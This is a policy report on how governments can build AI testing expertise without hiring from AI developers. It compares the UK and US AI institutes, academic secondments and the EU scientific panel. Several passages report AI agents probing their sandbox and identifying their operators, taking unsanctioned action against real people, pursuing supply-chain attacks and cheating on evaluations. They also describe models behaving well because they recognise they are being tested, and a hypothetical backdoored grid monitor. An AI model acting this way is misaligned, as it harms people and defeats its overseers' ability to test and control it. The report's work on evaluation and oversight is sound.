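# How governments can build AI technical capacity without hiring from AI companies

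## What governments need AI experts to do

Governments that oversee advanced AI need experts who can test AI systems, interpret the results and challenge developers' technical claims. Technical capacity is a government's ability to do this work, with its own expertise or borrowed expertise. Developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says governments need this ability because they can make effective AI policy only if they understand the technology better than they do today.

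Two of the best-known government testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre. AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. CAISSI opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until autumn 2026. AISI says its senior staff include people who led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In this report, "lateral hiring" means recruiting experienced staff from AI developers directly into government posts, and "developer alumni" are people who previously worked on models or safety at a developer.

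Instead of hiring from AI companies, governments can borrow academics, train career staff, call on security agencies and national laboratories, pay outside evaluators, or pass laws that require developers to hand over information. Whether any of these can replace hiring from AI companies depends on the task. The work consists of six tasks: designing an evaluation, eliciting a model's full ability, running tests securely, reading a developer's safety documents critically, negotiating model access, and investigating an incident.

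### Designing an evaluation

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes starting the design with risk modelling, in which staff trace a path from a capability they can measure, such as a certain kind of coding, to a harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. They then build tests around that path. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should read as if an inexperienced person wrote them.

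Then the designers choose a format. Automated question sets are cheap and cover many topics. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, a specialist probes the model by hand. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. These studies take a lot of time and suit only a few questions.

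Scoring a model's answers is difficult. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark automatically, but they give a less complete picture of a model than open-ended ones, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen explain in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*. Open-ended answers need a marking guide precise enough for another AI model to apply. Scores also need to be compared with human performance. AISI gave its questions to people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

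Nearly all of this knowledge exists outside AI developers. Biologists, nuclear specialists, penetration testers and statisticians work in universities, public laboratories and security agencies, and a government may know more than any company about who would attack and how. But people with world-class expertise in both AI and another relevant field are exceedingly rare, according to officials and outside practitioners interviewed for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). The interviewees said that specialists from two fields usually need longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language. The work is also slow, and AISI reports spending thousands of hours on its test suites.

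### Eliciting a model's full ability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a successful test result as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least that much. A failed test is much weaker evidence of the model's limits, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation is the work of prompting, tooling and tuning a model so that a test does not understate its ability.

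AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities. Testers can prompt the model to split a task into steps, give it a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other. The institute calls the work "part science, part craft" and cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

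Test results also depend on when evaluators stop the test. Evaluators cap how long an agent may work, and AISI notes that the caps used to matter little because many models got stuck early, whereas newer ones keep going. When AISI researchers raised the caps in *More compute, more capability*, measured capability changed too. *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, in The Decoder, puts the gain in success rates at up to 25 percent across seven benchmarks, with newer models benefiting most. Testers who keep last year's caps will therefore tend to underestimate this year's models. Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning it on the same tasks they later score, so AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

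Developers have their clearest lead here. Recent experience of training frontier models is hard to get elsewhere, and LawAI says the highest concentration of AI security talent is in the private sector. AISI asks for regular technical discussions, including on elicitation, with the developer staff who have the most experience of evaluating the model, which suggests that even a large government team cannot work everything out alone. But METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has built up some of this expertise outside the developers, and AISI has tried to pass on what its own testers have learned by publishing a checklist.

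### Running tests securely

Evaluators handle unreleased models, methods for removing safeguards, and notes on how to misuse a model once its safeguards are gone. In 2024 AISI mostly took the precautions that are standard for organisations with secrets, including regular penetration testing, need-to-know access, and code names for each main developer and each testing exercise. Security agencies and large technology companies have plenty of people who can do this security work.

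By 2026 the models being tested had also become a security problem. In April, AISI reported on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that its engineers had put in a sandbox (a sealed-off software environment). The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Later in the year, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In an October follow-up, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that others rely on). Containing such agents is a newer skill than securing a network, and it is probably scarce everywhere, including at AI developers.

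Governments also need people who can check that evaluation scores are valid. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An earlier AISI case study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, examined 6,390 records of agent activity for refusals, faulty tools and distinctive ways of failing. This work requires a methodical approach and some programming more than a background in training models.

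Experts have little time at any stage of testing. Under AISI's 2024 plan, automated tests would finish within a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a written report. Worrying results would trigger manual work and, at the top level, expert red-teaming that could take several weeks. To save time, AISI staff write the methods and draft the report before they receive the model.

### Reading safety documents critically

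Developers publish test results and safety arguments with their models. Government experts have to judge these, and ask how the developer got its numbers, even when the government has run no tests itself. Some of the arguments take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that reporting results only with safeguards switched on makes a system look less dangerous than it would be once users bypass them. A low score on a dangerous task may reflect the model's limits or a weak test, and full transcripts can help evaluators tell which. Good behaviour can also mislead if the model has recognised that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator (an organisation that tests a developer's models but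 is part of neither the developer nor government), raised that concern about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Statisticians, measurement scientists and academics who regularly review papers can do most of this work. Former employees of AI developers probably have one advantage, because they know what a thorough internal test looks like and may notice when a document leaves one out.

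### Negotiating model access

Model access is what an evaluator may use, from the public interface to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how it behaves). Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- Black-box access lets the evaluator send prompts and see the outputs, sometimes with the model's intermediate reasoning. It can include a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests.
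- Grey-box access adds limited views of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word fragment, and lets the evaluator train the model further on data of the evaluator's choosing.
- White-box access opens the internal workings fully, to inspect and to alter. The weights can still stay on the developer's servers if the evaluator works through a controlled interface.

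According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current third-party evaluations use black-box access. AISI's 2024 wish list went beyond this to include a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to fine-tune the model, and assurances that the developer would not log its tests. Evaluators also need enough time. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

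The negotiator has to know what access each conclusion requires and answer the developer's objections, some of which are sound. For example, sharing the probabilities a model assigns to word fragments can reveal its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies that auditors in other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, audit trails and on-site review rooms. The five authors listed affiliations with MIT and research groups in Cambridge, Brussels and London, and none with a developer, so this knowledge exists outside AI companies. A negotiator who has it may still lack leverage, which depends more on law than on expertise.

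### Investigating an incident

LawAI describes a hypothetical case in which US grid operators rely on an AI system to detect cyberattacks. Power flows begin to fluctuate, but the system reports "all clear" and no longer flags a kind of probe it used to catch. The operators suspect that a hostile state has planted a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour), but they find no malware and cannot simply switch the system off. Investigators would have to examine the model's internals, look for the trigger and design a way for humans to override the system while the grid keeps running.

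Investigating harmful behaviour by an AI system is partly ordinary cyber forensics, in which governments have long experience. The rest is closer to research, because investigators have to work out whether the behaviour came from the weights, the prompt, later fine-tuning or poisoned training data. Academics and non-profits study these questions, but the developer usually holds the weights and usage logs, so an outside investigator will often need its cooperation. LawAI expects that such experts will be needed within days or weeks, but even the faster federal hiring routes typically take three to six months.

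### How broad the need is

LawAI sorts AI security talent into eight categories. The table sets them against the six tasks; that matching is an interpretation, not LawAI's own.

| LawAI category | What these people do | Tasks they mainly serve |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand and control models | Elicitation, incidents |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Design tests, find weaknesses, analyse failures | Design, elicitation, incidents |
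| Multi-agent interactions | Study collusion and feedback between models | Design, incidents |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Track computing use, roll back or shut down systems | Secure testing, incidents |
| Adversarial defence | Protect weights, remove backdoors | Secure testing, incidents |
| Application-layer security | Block jailbreaks and protect interfaces | Secure testing, incidents |
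| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated data, verify its origin | Documents, incidents |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check controls against standards, write safety cases | Documents |

LawAI's typology has eight categories of AI expertise, and its appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, which includes protecting data centres and storing model weights. Of the original eight, only model evaluation and red-teaming is in the staffing for all seven of LawAI's hypothetical crises. Because LawAI wrote the typology for emergencies, it has no category for negotiating access. It also leaves biologists, chemists and nuclear specialists to the wider response team, whereas a testing programme needs these specialists from the start.

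### Why a government might avoid depending on developer alumni

According to LawAI, the private sector covers nearly the full range of these skills, so a government that recruits elsewhere gives up some expertise, though it may have good reasons to. Frontier developers employ only hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security, and many are foreign nationals who cannot get a US security clearance. Top researchers can earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal salaries are capped at six. Many hold shares or options in the companies they would oversee and would be reluctant to sell them for a short government posting. If a testing body draws its staff from a few companies, rival firms and opposition politicians can easily use that to attack its findings, however good the work is.

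### Four yardsticks

This report compares the routes on cost, speed, depth and independence. Cost is what the government pays in salaries, fees and staff time to manage outsiders. Speed is the time until useful work begins, including recruitment, training and clearances. In the United States, a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Depth is how many of the six tasks a route covers, and which ones. Independence is how little the people doing the work rely on developers for income, shares, a next job or access to models. For example, an academic on loan may own no shares in a developer but still need its goodwill to get access to its model.

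## Hiring from developers: the British and American AI institutes

AISI and CAISI have both relied on former employees of AI developers for technical leadership, so they are the baseline for judging other ways of finding experts. Neither has hired only from developers, and AISI in particular has also employed academics, security officials and career civil servants.

### Who the institutes hired

The UK launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in 2023, building on an existing government taskforce, with £100 million in initial funding. In a February 2024 progress report, AISI said that since October it had hired leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, taken on 23 researchers and begun testing models before release. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and now has over 100. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces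 the hiring of an AISI strategist, puts the institute's total staff in the "hundreds".

Jade Leung is the best-known member of AISI's staff to have worked for an AI developer. She was governance lead at OpenAI, as Markson noted in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025), and became AISI's chief technology officer in 2024. Chief scientist Geoffrey Irving and research director Chris Summerfield have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

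None of AISI's directors so far came from a developer. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, had worked on Brexit, COVID-19 strategy and domestic affairs in the prime minister's private office, according to his government profile, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. In August 2026 the government chose Henry de Zoete as director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. De Zoete had founded a technology start-up, but had also advised the prime minister on AI and led the work to set up AISI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

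Nate Burnikell, now AISI's chief strategy officer, is a career official who rose to lead its technical research and evaluation teams. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists earlier work on COVID-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. AISI has therefore used developer alumni mainly for scientific direction and relied on people who know government to run the organisation.

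The US government set up CAISI in 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on alignment (making models behave as intended). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as small but widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Britain's AISI has more than three times as many staff.

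### Why the budget comparisons differ

Journalists have put AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's and at about eight times CAISI's, depending on the figure used for CAISI. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, spreads that loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which brings CAISI's 2026 total to about $15 million.

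AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Transformer uses a figure of $15 million for the American budget and describes the British one as "almost six times" as large (5.7 times by this conversion). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, uses $10 million and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, which is 8.6 times as large by the same conversion.

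The lower ratio is fairer for fiscal year 2026. But the loan covered only the period to September 2026, so the higher ratio is closer to the position since then, unless Congress has added money. The loan's purpose was also narrower than the centre's present mandate, as IFP acknowledges. It was for testing AI models and their safeguards, and for helping federal agencies manage risks and adopt AI securely.

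The gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. American proposals vary widely:

| Annual funding for CAISSI | What the figure represents |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 |
| $15 million | The appropriation plus half of the loan |
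| $20 million | H.R. 9363, a bill to establish the centre in law |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for basic evaluations and standards |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the 2025 AI Action Plan asks of the centre |
| $100 million | The estimate of Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored H.R. 9363 |

The $20 million in the bill reflects House rules as much as a judgement of need. Transformer explains that those rules stop a bill from authorising more than a limit set by the Appropriations Committee. The president's request also predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in spring 2026.

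IFP's estimates can also be used to cost the other routes. IFP estimates that one technical post costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200 and overheads. At that rate, the $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP applies the same rate to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

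The centre could get money from NIST as well as from Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP says NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of it. The centre is therefore short of money partly because of how NIST sets its priorities.

### Pay and hiring rules

The General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, stops at $195,200. Bonuses can raise an employee's total pay to at most $250,600, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration. The brief compares this with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. That median is approximate because it comes from the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi. An engineer who earned it and moved to the top General Schedule salary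 would take a pay cut of about three-fifths.

NIST can pay some senior scientists above the ceiling through special categories, and the federal personnel office can approve higher pay for critical positions. Both options still pay far less than the seven- and eight-figure packages top researchers can earn at developers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the centre should recruit people for "tours of duty". A short posting limits how much income a recruit gives up, but the centre has to replace its experts more often.

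The US government has done more to speed up selection than to make the jobs attractive. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip much of the usual process for jobs with too few candidates. In a notice for technical staff at the centre, NIST asks for a résumé of no more than two pages and judges applicants on experience alone, without counting degrees. It does not rank them or give veterans the usual preference. Salvador and colleagues say this authority covers technical AI jobs across government through 2028, but that it only makes candidates easier to select, and finding suitable ones is harder.

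The terms in the same notice may put some people off. An appointment can run for up to four years without a new competition, but it may begin with a one-year trial, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the employee serves the public interest. Recruits must also disclose their finances within 30 days and every year afterwards. Salvador and colleagues also count the requirement to sell most shares in private technology companies as a deterrent. This requirement protects the centre's independence but falls hardest on people who have just left a developer.

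The AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own hiring process within civil service rules. According to its careers page, it takes applications on a rolling basis and typically gives technical candidates a coding test and two to four interviews. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, which matters because many leading researchers in the field work outside their country of birth.

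### What the teams have produced

AISI's cyber evaluations show what a well-funded team can do. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out a long sequence of attack steps. The ranges test whether a model can connect these steps, which it may fail to do even if it can complete each one as a separate hacking puzzle. AISI first ran seven models on two ranges it had built. When it tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it found that performance had continued to improve on the puzzles and had improved significantly on the simulated attacks. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the simulations from start to finish.

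In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These simulations don't show how often Astra would do the same in ordinary use.

The Astra test is also relevant to AISI's independence. Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was still AISI's chief technology officer when the institute published an unwelcome result about an OpenAI model. One case can't settle whether former developer staff tend to go easy on their old employers, but it counts against the idea that they always do. The concern about AISI's dependence on developers is harder to dismiss, because it can test models before their release only if developers cooperate.

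Open-weight models avoid that problem because anyone can download and test them. AISI compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed ones and found that their cyber abilities matched those of frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A government can use such a result to estimate how soon a dangerous ability will be available without a developer's controls.

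CAISI has evaluated both closed and open models. In late 2024, it and AISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It published evaluations of China's DeepSeek models in September 2025 and May 2026, including research on serious security weaknesses. It also assessed another open model, Kimi K3, with AISI. Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber tasks.

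Transformer compares the two teams using the safety documents that developers publish with their models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISSI found. This measure is imperfect because developers choose what to publish and the American team may report some findings privately, but the result is consistent with the teams' difference in size and funding.

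### The American centre loses its leaders and its public voice

Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI in April 2026. The White House removed him four days into the job, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

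AISI has also lost leaders, but in a more orderly way. Ilott moved to a more senior post in the department that houses the institute. Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American centre also became less open. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. AISI published the Kimi K3 assessment on its blog in July, so some of the centre's joint work could still reach the public that way.

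Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help outside researchers improve their own tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not oppose the role in classified testing that a June executive order gave the National Security Agency, and asked that the two bodies work together. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, such as details that would help an attacker, but a halt to all assessments goes further and leaves outsiders unable to check the centre's work.

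In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to The Information, as reported by Reuters on CNA. They would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official gave coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political staff could alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

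### Which problems better recruitment could solve

Recruitment does cause some of these problems. The pay gap and the rules on shareholdings both shrink the pool of candidates. Burns's removal suggests that a recruit's former employer can also become a political liability. A director from a university or from NIST's own staff would not have had the association with Anthropic, though the White House could still have removed that person for another reason.

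The larger American problem is that the centre lacks authority, since no one in the federal government or at a developer has a legal duty to act on its findings. That would be equally true if all its staff were borrowed professors or career scientists. When the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

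AISI has no direct regulatory powers either. It gets its influence from working relationships with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. It also had influence through its chief technology officer, Leung, who was the prime minister's AI adviser for about a year before leaving both jobs at the same time. This has worked better than the American arrangement, but it depends on particular people and on a government that wants to listen.

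A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would establish the American centre in law, making it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The House science committee unanimously approved the bill in June 2026. Transformer expects that the added stability would also help the centre recruit. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, War or State departments, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with safety work.

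A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license the organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would need a licensed auditor, but they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. To give the centre's findings force, Congress would have to specify who must respond to them and what happens if a developer refuses.

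## Borrowing academics: joint posts and temporary assignments

Governments can borrow experts from universities instead of hiring them outright. The expert keeps their university job, works for the government part-time or for a few years, and then goes back. Some of AISI's research leaders are Oxford professors, and the EU has created a panel of outside scientists to help oversee general-purpose AI. American agencies borrow academics under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970.

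### How an IPA assignment works

An Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment is a temporary posting to a federal agency. The candidate must have worked for an eligible employer for at least 90 days. Eligible employers include universities, state and local governments, non-profit research organisations, and federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are privately run but work mainly for a government sponsor. For-profit companies are not eligible, so an agency cannot use the Act to borrow staff from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. LawAI is less sure about OpenAI, which has both non-profit and for-profit parts.

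The IPA therefore excludes people who currently work for an AI developer, but not those who used to. Someone who left OpenAI for a university would qualify after 90 days there. LawAI wants Congress to consider opening the Act to companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. That change would make borrowing easier, but it would also remove the exclusion of developers' current employees, which distinguishes this route from lateral hiring.

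Each agency finds its own candidates. If a candidate works for a non-profit that is new to the scheme, the agency has to certify the employer, which it can do only once it has a candidate in the process. The certification is permanent, and other agencies can rely on it. Next, the agency and the employer negotiate an agreement that covers the candidate's duties and who pays. The whole process usually takes three to six months and can take a year.

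The agency can pay all, some or none of the expert's salary and travel costs. A foundation can also pay, by giving the money to the expert's employer. An assignment may therefore cost the government nothing, or it may let an agency match a professor's salary even if it is above the federal pay ceiling.

An agreement lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it once for up to two more. After four continuous years, the expert must return to their employer for at least 12 months. The expert can work full-time, part-time or only when needed. Either side can end the assignment at any time, and it ends automatically if the expert leaves that employer.

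Assignees generally follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as federal employees. After they leave, they face limits on advising others, including their own university, about the work they did in government. They can lead projects and assign work, but they cannot appraise, reward or discipline federal staff.

LawAI compares the IPA with two other ways to bring in outsiders quickly. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants for specialised work, or use Schedule A, a group of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process.

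| | IPA assignment | Expert or consultant | Schedule A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Staff of universities, non-profits, FFRDCs and state or local governments | Anyone, including developer staff | Usually anyone, though one version is only for university faculty |
| Who pays | The agency and the employer negotiate | The agency, up to a base rate of about $163,000 a year, unless the expert waives pay | The agency, on the General Schedule |
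| Main limit on the work | No supervision of federal staff | No supervision, and no work that regular employees already do | Varies by version |
| Time limit | Two years, plus two more | None for as-needed work; two years for work above half-time | Varies, from 60 days a year to four years |
| Time to arrange | Usually three to six months | Can be short, but internal reviews may slow it | Usually weeks or months |

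Because consultants are banned from doing regular employees' work, a testing body may struggle to justify using one for evaluations once it has its own evaluators. The faculty version of Schedule A may suit a part-time professor better. It allows up to 130 working days a year and needs no agreement with the university, but the agency has to pay the whole salary.

### Oxford professors at AISI

Yarin Gal, a machine learning researcher, and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, have both been research directors at the AI Security Institute (AISI) while holding posts at Oxford. AISI's *Careers* page names them to attract applicants and says that recruits will work with "field leaders". It also advertises more than 30 partnerships with research organisations and the chance to publish, which academics need to do for their careers.

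A part-time post lets a government get scientific direction from people who might never give up a professorship for a civil service job. The two professors' contribution is hard to measure because they worked alongside Geoffrey Irving, who came from industry, and a large full-time staff. Summerfield has also worked at Google DeepMind, so borrowing from a university still brought in someone who had worked for an AI company.

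### What borrowed academics cost the National Science Foundation

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds about a quarter of the federally supported basic research at American universities. It calls its borrowed academics "rotators", and most of them come on IPA assignments. They mainly help decide which research to fund, so their work is closer to judging a developer's safety documents than to testing a model. In 2012 IPA rotators made up about 12% of NSF's workforce, compared with less than 1% at each of five other science agencies, including NASA and the Energy Department.

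The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) compared 184 full-time assignees with permanent staff in similar jobs. The assignees cost $6.7 million a year more, or about $36,000 each. Higher salaries accounted for about $16,400 of the per-person difference, and living expenses and trips home to continue research added about $13,700. The audit did not estimate the cost of the extra administrative work from frequent turnover.

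Rotators could also spend up to 50 working days a year on their own research, and 93% of them took part in that programme in 2012. An agency would probably have to offer similar terms, because few active researchers will drop their own projects for two years, but it may then lose about a fifth of an expert's working year.

Computing experts are especially expensive. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *A Workforce Strategy and Evaluation of Results Could Improve Use of Rotating* (2018) that 63 of NSF's 162 IPA rotators in 2017 earned more than the top rate for senior federal executives. Those 63 earned about $224,000 on average, and 36 of them worked in the computing or engineering directorates. That average is still less than half the median pay that Salvador and colleagues give for software engineers at AI companies, although the two figures are several years apart.

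NSF then tried to reduce the cost. For new agreements from fiscal year 2017, it asked employers to cover 10% of pay and benefits, limited paid trips home to 12 a year and stopped replacing lost consulting income. The employers of 54 of the 55 rotators affected paid their share. Total spending on rotators fell from $44.5 million to $39.1 million in a year, partly because NSF had 13 fewer rotators. The cost per rotator fell by only about 5%, from roughly $254,000 to $241,000. The saving would probably have grown as older agreements ended.

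### Turnover and authority

NSF's staffing plan described constant turnover as a problem. One employee told GAO that a rotator had taken an executive job without a permanent deputy and had spent an inefficient first year learning how the agency worked. NSF usually dealt with this by pairing a rotator with a career official, and in November 2017 such pairs led six of its seven scientific directorates. Two executives spoke well of the arrangement, but GAO interviewed only a few people and warned that their views might not be typical.

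Turnover can also affect permanent staff. One NSF employee told GAO that she saw no chance of promotion because executive jobs always passed from one rotator to another, though another employee had risen to an executive post. GAO also found that NSF had never fully evaluated what rotators contributed, so the agency has much weaker evidence of their benefits than of their costs. NSF said such an evaluation was difficult because rotators worked so closely with permanent staff.

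NSF also gave rotators more authority than the rules allowed. The federal personnel office made clear in 2022 that people on loan could not perform all the duties of a supervisor. More than two years later, rotators still held 27 of NSF's 279 supervisory posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). They directly supervised 197 people, and another 827 worked further down their chains of command.

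A reorganisation in 2025 ended the practice. NSF's staff memo *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) announced plans to move rotators out of senior executive posts and cut the agency's temporary workforce from 368 to a target of 70. The 368 included visiting experts and fixed-term employees as well as rotators, according to FedScoop. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) later reported that career staff led all seven directorates that had a head.

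An American testing body could therefore borrow a professor to design its evaluations, but it would need a federal employee to manage the team. A professor who wants to run the organisation has to take a government post. Arvind Raman, the acting head of the American AI testing centre, was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined the Commerce Department, according to the Financial Express (2026).

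### The EU's scientific panel

The EU AI Act gives outside scientists a formal role in oversight without making them officials. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. An implementing regulation from 2025 allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects them for their technical expertise and must ensure fair gender and geographic representation.

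Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. These rules would exclude a developer's employee. Article 68 does not address research grants or free computing from a developer, so whether these would also disqualify someone depends largely on how strictly the Commission reads "independence".

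The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons in the alert. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but it does not have to. Panel members also advise on evaluation methods, and the Commission can appoint them to carry out evaluations.

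Scientists at the American testing centre have no comparable way to formally raise a concern with a body that can act on it. But a panel of part-time advisers cannot replace a permanent testing team. An alert needs evidence, which panel members will often have to get from public models, published research or the AI Office.

### How independent borrowed academics are

Tenured professors have less reason than recruits from industry to please a possible future employer, because no developer controls their salaries and they have jobs to return to. Many professors also own no shares in a developer.

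But many academics have other sources of income. In 2012 NSF replaced lost consulting income for 58 of the 184 rotators in its cost audit, at an average of $5,726 each. The auditors did not say who the clients were, and many probably had nothing to do with AI. NSF no longer makes these payments to new rotators, who can now keep consulting in their own time if the agency's lawyers approve.

Academic AI researchers can have close ties to the companies they would assess. A developer may fund a professor's laboratory, provide free computing or early access to a model, or employ the professor one day a week. The professor's students may also hope to work there. A financial disclosure form will show shares and consulting fees, but it may omit computing credits and will almost certainly omit the students' job prospects. A government should ask about all of these ties before assuming that a university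 researcher is independent.

NSF's experience also suggests that disclosure is not enough. Its rotators often had grants from the agency and worked for universities that wanted more. NSF's computer system warned them when they opened a file on a project they had once led, but they could click past the warning. Auditors asked three rotators to try this for the NSF Office of Inspector General's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017). All three were visibly uncomfortable but got in, and one could read the confidential reviews of her own proposal.

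The auditors also found that three rotators had applied to NSF for new grants in 2014 while working there, which the rules forbid. NSF funded two of the proposals, one for $783,506 on the day the rotator's assignment ended. NSF's lawyers said two of the three applications were to continue existing work, which the rules allow. The agency accepted most of the audit's recommendations but judged the risk of rotators opening their own files too low to justify changing the system.

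A testing body could avoid the first problem by blocking access to files instead of relying on people to stay out of them. Recusal, where a person steps aside from a case, would be harder. NSF handles proposals from many universities, so a rotator who avoids one university's proposals still has plenty to do. But there are only a few frontier developers, so a professor with ties to two of them might have to step aside from much of the institute's work.

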